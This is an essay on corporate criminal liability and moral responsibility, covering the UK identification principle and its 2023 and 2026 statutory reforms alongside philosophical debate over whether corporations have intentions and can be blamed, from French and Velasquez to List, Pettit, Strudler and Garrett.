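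A public inquiry found that the company suffered from a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged it, as P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter, and in 1990 a judge ruled that a company could in principle commit that crime. But he later directed the jury to acquit. Under the identification principle, the company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to count as the company was himself guilty of manslaughter, and the judge found too little evidence against any such person. The prosecutors could not combine one manager's ignorance with another's neglect to make up the crime. Lord Justice Bingham had already rejected that approach in a case about the inquest.

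French would not have needed a guilty manager to hold the company responsible. Nobody intended the ship to sail with its doors open, but the company's own practice was to sail on time unless somebody reported a problem, and the deaths arguably resulted directly from that practice.

The first English company convicted of manslaughter, OLL Ltd, was much smaller. Four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and in 1994 a jury convicted both the company and Peter Kite, the activity centre's managing director. Kite ran the business himself, and former instructors had warned him in writing about safety, so it was easy to identify the company's directing mind and show what he knew. If he had run a ferry company with several layers of management between him and the boats, he might well have been acquitted, in which case the company would have been too.

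The government accepts this criticism. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) says that the principle put small firms at a disadvantage, because one or two directors usually oversee everything they do. Cronin's *Reforming Corporate Fraud Regulation in the UK* (2015) adds that the principle is especially unsuited to fraud that pervades an organisation. She cites the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, in which hundreds of financial businesses sold policies worth an estimated £50 billion and had paid about £22 billion in compensation by early 2015. It is unlikely that every one of these businesses had a dishonest director who planned the mis-selling. Cronin proposes that courts should attribute a guilty mind directly to the organisation, as Bant's systems intentionality does, without first having to find a guilty individual.

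Another objection applies even when the principle works well. Once we know that Kite was guilty and was the directing mind of OLL, we know all there is to know about OLL's guilt, because the principle just attributes the director's guilt to the company. An English judge came close to saying this in *R v McDonnell* (1966), which held that a man who was solely responsible for running a company could not conspire with it, because a conspiracy requires two minds. On this principle, a company can never be guilty of a crime that requires a guilty mind while everyone in it is innocent, so the autonomy thesis could never be true of such crimes.

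Defenders of the principle can reply that it at least relies on a real mind. French had to infer Gulf's reasons from its policies, so his critics could always call those reasons metaphors, whereas Kite literally had a state of mind. If criminal guilt requires somebody actually to have known or intended something, the identification principle meets this requirement, and the jury can decide the matter with ordinary evidence. This is a good reason to prefer it as a rule for convicting people. It is a weaker reason to prefer it as an account of corporate guilt, because the doubt was about whether OLL itself had a mind, and the principle is consistent with Haldane's view that a company has no mind of its own.

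### From directing minds to senior managers

Parliament has responded by lowering the level of seniority required. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, bribery or money laundering, if a "senior manager" commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. This rule applies to offences committed on or after 26 December 2023. A senior manager is an individual who, whatever their job title, plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The word "individual" presumably excludes an AI system that coordinates a firm's work.

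The rule now covers every kind of offence. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), updated that May, lists reform of the identification doctrine among the Act's measures. Mondaq's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that section 250 repeals the 2023 provisions and replaces them with a single test for all crimes. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The common-law principle still applies alongside the new test.

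Slaughter and May call this an extraordinary shift in the law, at least on paper. Regional managers and heads of divisions may now count as senior managers, and a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures. The crime need not benefit the company either. If a senior manager diverts the company's money into his own account, the company might be guilty of a fraud against itself, although Mondaq considers this unsettled. By contrast, the government's 2025 factsheet says that the changes "largely codify what already exists in law". That is hard to believe of a reform meant to convict companies that the existing law let go. Nobody yet knows how courts will apply the new test, and by May 2026 prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

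The reform makes more people count as the company, but it still requires one of them to have committed the whole offence. Mr Clement would probably not qualify, since one shop is hardly a substantial part of Tesco. If five senior managers each know a fifth of what makes a practice criminal, no manager is guilty and so neither is the company. Parliament had already dropped this requirement for deaths like those on the *Herald*. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care, with senior management playing a substantial part in the breach. The later Acts use the 2007 Act's definition of a senior manager, but not its test of how the organisation as a whole managed its activities.

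### Legal guilt and moral blame

Suppose a regional manager commits an environmental crime in the course of his work. Under the identification principle, his company will probably not be guilty if he does it at the beginning of June 2026, but probably will be if he does it at the beginning of July. Nothing about the company changes in between, so it is hard to believe that it becomes a fitting target for moral blame during that month. A supporter of the reform could say that the company was to blame all along and that the old law did not reflect this. That may be right, but it relies on a standard of corporate blame independent of the law, which the identification principle does not contain.

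Some lawyers are happy to do without moral blame. Quaid's 1998 article, *The Assessment of Corporate Criminal Liability on the Basis of Corporate Identity*, reports that Celia Wells prefers to call companies "accountable", by which she means something less moral than French does. Brent Fisse thinks that companies cannot commit sins because they "lack a conscience in any real sense". Quaid agrees that a company's blameworthiness need not be moral, but she wants it to have some principled foundation. She suggests one from the sociologist Paul Fauconnet, who described how the ancient Greeks held whole cities responsible for what their leaders did. A city persisted through time as a person does, and it inherited its citizens' crimes along with their achievements.

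This explains how a city might still be guilty after its leaders have died, but only if the crime was the city's in the first place. A family may be proud of a great-grandfather's victories without being to blame for his crimes. To show that a leader's crime was also the city's, we need to know how his decision became the city's, and we can't infer that from his seniority alone.

A person's seniority is often evidence that the company itself acted. When a chief executive orders a bribe and the order passes down through the company's usual channels, most people will blame the company as well as him. But the company's decision structure has also adopted his decision and carried it out, so French's principle gives the same result. A manager who steals from his employer may be just as senior and just as guilty, yet hardly anyone would blame the company for the theft.

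## Does a decision structure give a corporation intentions of its own?

French's principle often matches our judgements about when to blame a company, but it could do so even if companies had no intentions. Two of French's critics, Manuel Velasquez and John Danley, thought the theory behind the principle was false. Danley mainly doubted that companies have intentions, while Velasquez also denied that a company's acts originate with the company.

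### Where an act originates

In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), Velasquez argues that the agent responsible for an act is the one in whom it "originates". Leaving negligence and omissions aside, he says that an act originates in an agent on two conditions:

- The agent formed a mental intention or plan to bring the act about, possibly with other people's help.
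- The agent carried out this plan through bodily movements that he directly controlled, as a person controls his own body.

Velasquez argues that a company's acts originate in the people who work for it, because the company has no mind to form a plan and no body to carry it out. He can accept that Gulf joined a cartel, since he thinks rules can make the executives' vote count as Gulf's joining, but he denies that the act originated in Gulf.

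French could reply that Gulf doesn't need to control X's arm, because X's raising his hand to vote and Gulf's deciding are one event. But this assumes that French may change the agent when he redescribes the event, which is the point in dispute. It seems better to ask why bodily movement should matter. Suppose a paralysed woman steers a wheelchair with an implant that reads signals from her brain. She moves no part of her body, but she surely steers the chair, because it goes where she means it to go.

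Unlike a wheelchair, a company's employees can refuse an order, resign or do the job badly, so any control a company has over its acts depends on other people's choices. Still, a company with supervisors and the power to dismiss people can often get its plans carried out quite reliably. If Gulf has plans of its own, its lack of a body doesn't look like a decisive reason to deny that it acts on them. So Velasquez's argument depends mostly on his other condition, that the agent must have a mind to form the plan.

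### The choir and the traffic jam

In 2003 Velasquez attacked an argument that many collectivists use to show that a company is more than its members. They observe that a company has properties that none of its members has. Gulf, for example, may have joined the cartel for profit although X, Y and Z all had other reasons. They argue that if Gulf were only the people in it, whatever is true of Gulf would also be true of those people.

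Velasquez says this argument commits the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A choir may be loud enough to hear across a valley even though no single singer is, but that does not mean the choir contains anything besides singers.

Collectivists can answer that a choir's loudness is the sum of the singers' loudness, whereas Gulf's reason isn't the sum of X's, Y's and Z's reasons. That's true, but it doesn't show that Gulf is an agent. A traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, so its direction isn't the sum of theirs, yet a traffic jam is not an agent. Collectivists need to show that a company has a property that only agents have, such as an intention.

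Velasquez thinks that companies have only as-if intentions. We attribute an as-if intention to something because doing so helps us describe or predict it, without claiming that it has a mental state. A sailor may say that the wind wants to put him on the rocks, and thinking of it this way may even help him steer, but he doesn't believe that the wind wants anything. On Velasquez's view, "Gulf wants higher profits" is the same sort of remark.

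However, the wind doesn't shift to catch the sailor if he changes course, whereas Gulf will probably look for another way to raise the price of uranium if a government blocks one. Gulf also records its aims, and its employees consult these records when making decisions. Velasquez can reply that the employees do all the looking and consulting, so the only mental states involved are theirs. The disagreement is then about whether an intention must be a mental state like a human being's or can be anything that plays the same role.

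### Charts and chess computers

Danley replied to French in an essay also called *Corporate Moral Agency*, subtitled *The Case for Anthropological Bigotry*. One of his objections is that a company's decision structure doesn't show how its people really make decisions. The organisation chart may give the choice of supplier to a committee when everyone knows that the production director chooses and the committee signs. *Seeing the elephant*, which approaches corporate moral agency through the study of organisations, opens with a quotation making the similar point that organised groups "are limited in ability to agree on goals, to communicate, and to cooperate".

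Danley argues that French would ruin the theory in a different way if he dropped the organizational chart and described decisions as people really make them, because he needs a standard for telling which acts are the company's. If the decision structure is whatever people in the company do, then a post-room clerk who signs a cartel agreement conforms to it as much as the board does.

I would not give Danley this point, because a description of what people do can include the standards they apply to one another.

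French took the idea of recognition rules from Hart, who held that such a rule exists only because officials follow it and criticise anyone who doesn't. Suppose a firm's handbook requires the board to approve every loan, but in practice the treasurer's approval is enough. The treasurer tells off a clerk who delays a loan to wait for the board, and sacks another who arranges a loan without asking him. This practice still separates the firm's loans from unauthorised ones, even though it differs from the handbook.

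Danley also argues that if the decision structure, including the company's charter, defined what the company does, no company could act illegally. He presumably means that charters authorise only lawful business, so any crime would fall outside the structure and belong to the employees alone. This would be a problem for a theory meant to show how companies can do wrong. French can avoid the problem by counting established customs as policy, but he then has to let those customs override the charter.

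Danley's best-known objection concerns the word "intend". French claims to use it in the same sense as his opponents, but Danley thinks that a company intends in a very different sense from a biological person. He adds that in French's sense, we could also say that plants, animals and machines, such as a chess computer, have intentions. In the 1990s, French more or less conceded that he had changed the word's meaning when he stopped claiming that a company's intentions consist of desires and beliefs.

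The chess computer is a weaker objection. It may be sensible to say that the computer intends to take a bishop, in a thin sense of "intends", and that Gulf intends to raise prices in the same sense. But anyone who says this cannot also claim, as French did, that every intentional agent is a moral person, unless they would blame the computer for cheating if somebody programmed it to cheat.

Danley compared a company to a machine that people design, modify and operate, "controlled by the few for the benefit of the few". He thought we should direct our concern at the operators and designers. This makes sense when a machine does what its operators want, but a company's procedures can produce a decision that none of its directors favours.

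### Functional agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used this possibility to give what is probably the best defence of corporate intentions. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets out the definition of an agent in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An agent is a system that has:

- representational states, or beliefs, about what its surroundings are like;
- motivational states, or desires, about how it would like them to be;
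- a capacity to act on its surroundings so as to satisfy those desires.

Anything that meets these conditions is a functional agent, whatever it is made of. Gulf seems to meet them. Its reports and forecasts represent the uranium market, its policies set goals, and it signs contracts to pursue those goals. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, says that corporations count as agents "in a straightforward sense".

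The functional account supplies the desires that were missing from French's later theory of corporate plans. On this account, Gulf desires higher profits if something in its structure regularly steers its decisions towards them. This also gives us a better test for the case of the three bribed executives: we can ask what Gulf would have done if joining the cartel had meant a loss. If X, Y and Z would still have voted to join, and nobody else at Gulf would have stopped them, then profit was not Gulf's reason for joining.

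An individualist might accept all of this and still treat Gulf's beliefs and desires as a fiction. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three ways to do so. The first treats talk of group agents as a metaphor, and the second treats it as a model that social science could manage without. Velasquez's as-if intentions would fit either. The third holds that the agency belongs to particular individuals who speak for the group, which is close to the identification principle. Moen attributes this third view to Thomas Hobbes, who held that when a committee speaks for a group, the voice of its majority counts as the voice of all. Pettit thinks Hobbes overlooked a problem with majorities.

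### A board votes on a recall

Suppose a board of three directors must decide whether to recall a product. They agree that the company should recall it if and only if the defect is serious and a fix is feasible. Their opinions are as follows:

| | The defect is serious | A fix is feasible | Recall the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
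| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Most directors believe the defect is serious, most believe a fix is feasible, and most believe the company should not recall the product, although all agree that it should if both conditions hold. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The idea goes back to work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges.

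The board can resolve the difficulty in more than one way. Under a premise-based procedure, it votes on the two conditions and accepts whatever follows from them, so it recalls the product even though two of the three directors oppose the recall. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the recall and rejects it, and must then give up the claim that both conditions hold.

A cleverer way of counting the votes won't help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent judgements while meeting these conditions:

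- It accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member.
- It gives every member's opinion equal weight.
- It settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

The recall shows why. "The defect is serious", "a fix is feasible" and "we should not recall" each have two votes. If two votes are enough to accept a claim, the board accepts all three and contradicts itself. If they aren't, the board has to reject "the defect is serious" and accept the opposite, which has only one vote. One vote must then also be enough to accept "we should recall", so the board recalls the product for a defect it doesn't consider serious. Requiring unanimity would leave the board with no opinion on any of the questions, and it would still have to do something about the product.

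The premise-based procedure can require a decision that every director opposes. With two conditions, it gives the board exactly Director A's opinions, so a sceptic may suggest that the company has simply adopted his view. But suppose the directors add a third condition, that the company can trace the product's owners. A now rejects only this condition, B rejects only the condition that a fix is feasible, and C doubts only that the defect is serious. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, so the procedure requires a recall, although all three directors oppose one for different reasons.

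This is much better evidence for French's view than his own example. In his example, X, Y and Z had different reasons for joining the cartel, but they all voted to join it. Here the company reaches a decision that every director thinks mistaken, and it will act on it by printing notices and paying refunds. To work out the company's decision, we need to know the board's procedure as well as the directors' opinions, since the same opinions lead to a recall under one procedure and not under another.

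As Strudler explains, List and Pettit still hold that a group agent supervenes on its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot change unless some of the members' attitudes change. He compares this to the colour of a tomato, which depends on the tomato's molecules. The company's decision can also change when the board adopts a new procedure, so the relevant attitudes must include the members' acceptance of that procedure as well as their opinions about the product.

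However, the dilemma does not prove that the company is an agent. Three friends could choose a restaurant by a premise-based vote and end up at one that none of them wanted, without forming a new agent. The dilemma also concerns judgements, whereas an intention involves having a goal and keeping to it. If the company keeps to its judgement, arranges other decisions to fit it and revises it when new evidence arrives, the company starts to look like a functional agent. The dilemma shows that such an agent's attitudes need not be the sum of its members' attitudes, but we have to establish separately that the agent exists.

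Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such an agent could come to exist. Pettit says that a group becomes an agent when its members undertake to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how a group could take this step without already being an agent. A possible answer is that the members take it individually. The founders of a company, for example, are already agents, and each can agree to abide by a voting procedure. This would also help French explain where the first corporate policies came from, although it would mean that individuals gave the company its independence from them.

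### Directors who vote tactically

Moen accepts the mathematics but denies that it reveals a group mind. He relies on a principle of parsimony, which List and Pettit also accept, that we should not attribute more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. Moen argues that we can explain the board's decisions by what the directors want, given that they can vote tactically.

Suppose the original board uses the premise-based procedure, and B and C mainly want to prevent a recall. B can vote that the defect is not serious, although she thinks it is, and C can vote that a fix is not feasible, although he thinks it is. Both conditions then fail by two votes to one, and the company doesn't recall the product. Moen infers that if B and C vote honestly instead, each cares more about getting the company to accept a particular premise than about the recall. The chairman may also have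 some control over the result, since he can put only the recall to a vote. Moen cites theorems showing that when there are three or more possible outcomes, any procedure that doesn't make one person a dictator can be manipulated in this way.

Defenders of group agency often say that we needn't explain a company's behaviour director by director, since we don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Moen replies that neurons are not strategic agents, and he is right that this weakens the comparison. But his own explanation seems to fit however B votes. He treats a dishonest vote as evidence that she cares about the outcome and an honest vote as evidence that she cares about the reasons. She might vote honestly only because she thinks it wrong to lie to the board, and then be dismayed by the recall. In that case the procedure explains the decision better than anything B wanted.

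Moen's other example is a stronger objection. Suppose all three directors believe that the defect is serious, but B and C don't want a recall and are unsure how the others will vote. To be safe, they both vote that the defect is not serious. The company now officially believes something that every director knows to be false. List and Pettit describe members as the group's "eyes and ears", but here B and C deliberately give the group false information.

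Suppose the defect later hurts someone. The official judgement implies that the company didn't know about the defect, which would give it an excuse. The identification principle does better because it can attribute the directors' knowledge to the company. A supporter of the functional account should say that a company's beliefs show in everything it does, not only in its minutes. If the company quietly sets money aside for injury claims, that is good evidence that it believes the defect is serious. If it does nothing like this, the functional account has trouble explaining why the company seems to have known.

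Moen disputes that treating suitably organised groups as agents helps us to predict and explain what they do, but he doesn't deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible. In a separate paper, he quotes List's remark that it is now "relatively widely accepted" that such groups can be intentional agents.

### Volkswagen and the pirate ship

Strudler grants that some groups have beliefs and intentions, and that these can differ from their members' in the way Pettit describes. But the discursive dilemma doesn't show who belongs to the group. Strudler argues that when a large listed company appears to commit a serious wrong, a group other than the company committed it.

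Strudler's main example is Volkswagen. Under the direction of managers, its engineers developed "defeat devices" for diesel cars that switched on during emissions tests and made the engines appear cleaner than they were. Because the engineers and managers were acting in their official roles, French would say that Volkswagen deceived the regulators. Strudler took a similar view in a 2000 article with William Laufer. He has since renounced it, though he admits he has not persuaded Laufer.

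Strudler asks which people make up the agent called Volkswagen. If only the managers do, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming the managers. For corporate agency to mean anything more, the agent must include ordinary employees. But most employees did jobs like fitting windscreens, cleaning floors and serving food, and the people behind the scheme hid it from them.

Strudler compares such a company to a ship that three pirates have captured. They enslave the crew, agree to sail south, and turn the wheel while the crew is scrubbing the deck. Strudler says only the pirates turned the ship. The crew had no part in the decision and did not authorise it, so they are no more part of the agent that turned the ship than the parrots and rodents on board are. He thinks a suitable connection between a person's will and the group's goals or plans could make that person part of such an agent.

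Pettit suggests that employees have this connection because they commit to supporting what the company's spokespersons say. Strudler finds this implausible. An electrician at Volkswagen agrees to follow orders about wiring, but she has no reason to promise anything about the choice of tyres, let alone about fraud. Even when a company does wrong openly, working there doesn't amount to endorsing the wrongdoing. Someone may protest against her employer's weapons sales but keep her job because she needs the money.

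Strudler objects to French with two examples. In the first, he draws up an organisational chart that includes himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that allows him to commit a crime. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three have not acted as a group. In the second, Volkswagen dismisses Gustav, who trims its trees, and hires his new firm, so Gustav does the same work under the same direction. Strudler says it would be arbitrary for the trimming to stop being Volkswagen's act.

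Bratman's more recent work distinguishes a "kernel" of people who set an organisation's rules and favour them from a "penumbra" of people who merely go along with them, perhaps for the pay. Strudler accepts that the kernel might be a group agent, but he thinks the penumbra includes too many people. It would include Gustav the contractor, for example, because he has to follow Volkswagen's rules to enter the grounds and get paid. Strudler suspects that a large firm contains several group agents, such as one in accounting and another in research, and that none of them is the firm. He concludes that the state should stop prosecuting corporations, though he would still let victims be compensated from corporate funds.

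### How far Strudler's argument reaches

The examples used against French are the easiest to answer. The chart with Boris Johnson on it is not a counterexample because nobody follows it, and French requires a structure that people use, as he said in his reply to Danley. The Gustav example shows that a company's boundaries are unclear, but Volkswagen had its trees trimmed whether or not Gustav was on its payroll.

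The argument about redundancy is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with what Strudler has granted. If a board can reach a decision that none of its directors favours, then blaming the board may add something to blaming each director. Strudler can reply that this extra agent is the management, not Volkswagen. But the management acts with Volkswagen's money and in Volkswagen's name, and it can keep the same policies after every current manager has left. The fact that the floor cleaners took no part in its decisions is not enough reason to deny that this agent is Volkswagen.

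Strudler's reason is that a company must consist of its employees in general. Pettit disagrees, saying that a club's actions are those of its members, but that we can't identify a corporation with any class of members, so "we have little option but to speak about it as an entity apart". Strudler can fairly answer that such an entity still depends on some people, and ask which ones. But it may depend on different people for different things. Volkswagen's managers and engineers determined what it would do about emissions tests, while thousands of others enabled it to build and sell the cars.

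The pirate example obscures this because Strudler stipulates that the crew is scrubbing the deck and does nothing to move the ship south. He also says that rowing powers the ship, so a crew at the oars would move it south, though without having chosen to. Volkswagen's assembly workers resemble the rowers more than the deck scrubbers, because somebody had to build the cars before they could reach customers. We shouldn't blame the rowers or the assembly workers, and French doesn't claim that we should.

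Strudler's argument is also limited to large listed companies in which workers have no real say, so it doesn't obviously apply to a partnership or a workers' cooperative. Volkswagen is a doubtful case, because German law gives employees a part in running large firms, though Strudler replies that it is unclear how much influence they really have. If they did have a real say, his argument would seem to imply, oddly, that treating workers well makes it easier for Volkswagen to be a criminal in its own right.

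Strudler is most persuasive about cases like the emissions fraud, in which some people plan a wrong together and hide it from their colleagues. We can blame those people, and it is fair to ask what blaming the company adds. That question is harder to press in the imagined version of Tesco, where bonuses lead shops to leave old posters in their windows. No group of managers planned the deception, so there is no group whose guilt would make Tesco's redundant. Strudler could say that nobody deceived the customers on purpose. Anyone who doubts this will have to look for the intention in Tesco's practices.

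## From intentional action to moral responsibility

Even if we found an intention to deceive customers in Tesco's practices, Tesco might not be to blame, because having intentions isn't enough for moral responsibility. A cat intends to catch a bird, but nobody thinks the cat is morally responsible for killing it. French avoided this problem by assuming that every intentional agent is a moral person. Pettit thinks agency requires much less than moral personhood. He imagines a robot six inches high that rolls about on a table and sets fallen bottles upright. The robot is a functional agent, but he thinks blame requires abilities it doesn't have.

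### What blame requires

On Pettit's account, an agent is fit to be held responsible for an act on three conditions:

- It faced a choice that mattered.
- It could judge the options by the standards that people commonly expect one another to meet.
- It could choose as that judgement required, and for that reason.

He compares these conditions to the traditional catechism's "grave matter", full knowledge and full consent. People who generally can't make moral judgements or act on them, such as small children, are exempt from blame. People who have these abilities but couldn't use them on a particular occasion have an excuse, for example because they didn't know what was at stake, someone threatened them, or they broke a leg on the way to keeping a promise.

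A food company faces choices that matter, such as whether to sell a batch that may be toxic. To show that the company can also judge and control what it does, Pettit relies on what he calls conversability, which includes the ability to commit oneself by speaking. If a woman says she will come to a party and then stays at home, she can say that she changed her mind, but she can't very well say that she was wrong about what she intended, because she was making up her mind when she spoke, not reporting on it. Companies make up their minds through authorised spokespeople. If the officers sign a loan agreement under the company's rules, unhappy shareholders can't escape it by claiming that the officers misread the company's intention.

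Pettit then considers a company that pleads incapacity by announcing, for example, that it cannot judge whether selling toxic food is wrong. He replies that the announcement refutes itself, because the company would need the concepts of right and wrong to make it. This seems too quick, since an individualist will say that those concepts belong to the press officer who drafts the statement and not to the company. If the company regularly turned down profitable plans because its procedures had found them wrong, that would be better evidence that the company itself has the concepts.

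The company might say instead that it can't control its employees well enough to keep toxic food off the shelves. Pettit answers, more convincingly, that a company without inspectors can hire some, and that if it can give itself the capacity to live up to its judgements, then it has that capacity. It might fairly ask for more time after the first or second failure, but not indefinitely. The same answer applies to a company that attends only to profit. It can change what it attends to, for example by giving a safety committee a veto over its products, so it isn't exempt from blame as a small child is.

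Pettit also asks how we can blame a person whose lapse ultimately came from a misfiring in the brain. He answers that blaming people is a way of regulating what they do. We have reason to demand better of someone who can respond to the demand, whatever the neural cause of the lapse, but it is pointless to demand it of someone who could not respond because of ignorance or force. On his view, then, the usefulness of blame helps determine who is fit to be blamed.

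### When everyone has an excuse

Usefulness matters even more in Pettit's argument that we should blame companies. After a corporate disaster, the people involved often have decent excuses. They didn't know what their work would lead to, followed a well-established precedent, or were afraid of losing their jobs. If we excuse all of them and can't blame the company either, we are left with what Pettit has called a "responsibility deficit". He warns that people could then set up companies to profit from doing harm with relative impunity.

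Bhargava and Velasquez think this argument is confused. They say that agents, not actions, are responsible, and that a bad action does not create a certain amount of responsibility that someone must bear. If everyone who contributed to a disaster has an excuse, perhaps nobody is to blame. Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, call it "topsy-turvy" to start from the need to hold companies responsible and then look for a theory on which they are. They point out that a theory's effects on society do not determine whether it is true. They cite Pettit's deficit as the clearest example of this reasoning. They also cite the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, who argued that without corporate moral responsibility companies are "let off the moral hook".

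The critics are right that wanting somebody to blame doesn't show that there is somebody to blame, but this isn't quite how Pettit argues. According to Hasnas's *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* (2017), Pettit first tries to show that companies are fit for blame, and only then argues that we should blame them. He appeals to the responsibility deficit only in the second step, where practical considerations are appropriate. The criticism is fairer against Werhane, though it has some force against Pettit too, insofar as his account of fitness already depends on what blame achieves.

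Bhargava and Velasquez also reply to the warning about impunity by arguing that people who set up a company to do harm are morally responsible for setting it up, whatever excuses they later arrange for themselves. That is true, but it covers only deliberate schemes. Many companies that do harm started out honestly and adopted bad practices later, so there is no malicious founder to blame.

In his chapter, Hasnas grants that companies can be morally responsible but denies that we should hold them responsible. He argues that blaming companies achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve in other ways, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. We can compensate victims without blame, for example, because on his view a company can owe them restitution even if it was not morally responsible for their injuries.

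### Passing the blame to the members

There is a shortfall in responsibility only if we have looked properly at the individuals and found too little to blame them for. Garrett, in *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody has shown this. He isn't an individualist, since he thinks companies are moral agents in a secondary sense. He denies only that they bear some responsibility that cannot be redistributed to the people involved. Werhane and French had each offered a real case of what they claimed was such responsibility.

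Werhane's example was the American telephone company AT&T, which discriminated against women and minorities before 1973. It advertised for operators only under "Help Wanted – Women", and because of stereotypes, its managers did not consider women for management jobs. AT&T never admitted to discrimination, but it paid $15 million to 15,000 people who had "possibly" suffered from its promotion practices. Werhane thought such a policy might take shape as proposals moved from committee to committee, with each person adding very little, so that a series of blameless acts produced a corporate wrong.

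Garrett replies that the later managers were not blameless. They didn't start the practice, but they refused to challenge it even as it became more obviously at odds with accepted standards. Rich (2016) makes a related argument in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*. An employee who becomes aware of wrongdoing at work has a responsibility to the company to make it known, whereas someone who sees a neighbour do something bad isn't necessarily responsible for it. Rich leaves open whether an employee who keeps quiet is also personally to blame.

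French's example was the crash of a DC-10 airliner near Paris in March 1974. The manufacturer, McDonnell-Douglas, knew that the plane's doors were defective. Its records carried the stamps of three inspectors, falsely certifying that the company had modified the doors. French blamed lax inspection procedures that had become established practice at the company, and concluded that the individuals' responsibility did not "add up to" responsibility for the crash.

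Garrett reviews the evidence. Two of the inspectors denied under questioning that they had used their stamps to certify the doors. Either they were lying, or their superiors had approved the plane without checking it. Managers were under pressure to hurry because Turkish Airlines, which bought the plane, wanted it in service within twelve weeks. Introducing a wide-bodied jet normally took about two years. If the procedures were lax, that was because managers had established them and passed them on.

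Garrett also explains why some responsibility can seem to be left over. People who contributed to a disaster may have left the company before it happens, so those who remain may have to pay for more than they did. But having to pay for something is different from being to blame for it, and the people who left are still partly to blame. Garrett thinks that such disasters often come from a combined weakness of will, in which many people fail to act as they know they should and nobody has a wicked plan. Juries may hesitate to convict managers like these, but that doesn't move the responsibility from the managers to something else.

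Garrett's argument about the DC-10 seems stronger than French's. It is weaker when applied to people who couldn't see that something was wrong, as may have been true of some who wrote AT&T's recruiting brochures when much of society shared the company's prejudices. Bhargava and Velasquez's point about quantities is a problem for both French and Garrett. If blame doesn't come in fixed amounts, the individuals' shares can neither fall short of the company's total, as French claims, nor add up to it, as Garrett claims.

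It may be more useful to ask whether the company could have done something that no individual could. An inspector could have refused to stamp the records, but he couldn't have redesigned the inspection system. If a senior manager could have, we can blame the manager. But *Destination Disaster*, a book on the crash that Garrett quotes, describes a factory where everybody was responsible for something particular and nobody would accept general responsibility for anything. Suppose a redesign needed several departments to cooperate, and each reasonably believed that another was dealing with it. Then the company arguably failed although no individual did.

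### At the mercy of its members

Bhargava and Velasquez grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs, intentions and even feelings, but they still think companies are almost never to blame. They consider separately cases in which some of the people who brought about a corporate act are morally responsible for it and cases in which none of them are.

They argue that the company has an excuse if some of its members are responsible. It can act only through its members, and its intentions came from them, so it had no way to refuse. They compare the company to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he cannot help committing a crime. So the company isn't to blame, though perhaps it should feel something like regret.

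This comparison treats the company as separate from the members who force it to act. The neuroscientist is an outsider who bypasses his victim's way of making decisions. But on French's account, the Gulf executives' vote was Gulf's way of making decisions. Without its members, there would be no company for them to coerce. French's decision structure also gives the company ways to refuse. The board can reject an executive's plan, an auditor can block a payment, and a manager who ignores a policy can lose her job. People carry out these refusals too, but no particular wrongdoer can count on getting his way.

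The argument works for some companies. If the owner of a firm makes every decision himself and ignores every rule, the firm's structure can't constrain him, and it is hard to see what blaming the firm adds to blaming him. The argument also works for the managing director who rang Mr Clement out of spite, because he bypassed Tesco's procedures much as the neuroscientist bypasses his victim's judgement. But it doesn't follow that a company has an excuse when people use its procedures as intended.

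### The don and the toddler

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that even if no individual is responsible, it doesn't follow that the company is. Suppose someone sprays the word "ugly" on a Mondrian in a museum. A visitor isn't guilty of this just because he is capable of being guilty of it. Wanting it to happen wouldn't make him guilty either, just as a man who sets out to rob a shop but finds it already robbed isn't guilty of that robbery.

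A defender of corporate blame might add that the company's members caused the harm, even though they weren't to blame for it. The reply is a story about a mafia don who plans to kill a man called Sollozo at a wedding. He hasn't ordered any of his men to do it, because he wants to do it himself. The toddler he is carrying, his son, has got hold of a real gun, thinks it is a toy, and shoots Sollozo dead. The don intended Sollozo to die and his child caused the death, but the don didn't murder Sollozo, because his intention played no part in causing the shot. Bhargava and Velasquez say that defenders of corporate blame must explain how a company's intentions bring about what its members do.

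French's 1979 formula has this problem in the case of the three bribed executives, where Gulf's profit policy may be no more relevant to the vote than the don's plan is to the shot. But French's structure can supply the missing connection. In the telecommunications case, the employees paid bribes to further a group policy. If they would not have paid the bribes without that policy, it helped cause them, and did so through the group's normal channels. That may be hard to prove in court, but French's theory allows for it.

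Bhargava and Velasquez anticipate something like this and require a special kind of causal connection. A man who begs a hot-tempered friend to punch a rude barista isn't necessarily responsible for the punch, they say. He would be responsible only if he could *make* his friend do it, perhaps by coercion or hypnosis. They admit that a company can give its employees orders. But the company's orders come from its members, so they think it makes no sense to say that the company ordered its members to do anything.

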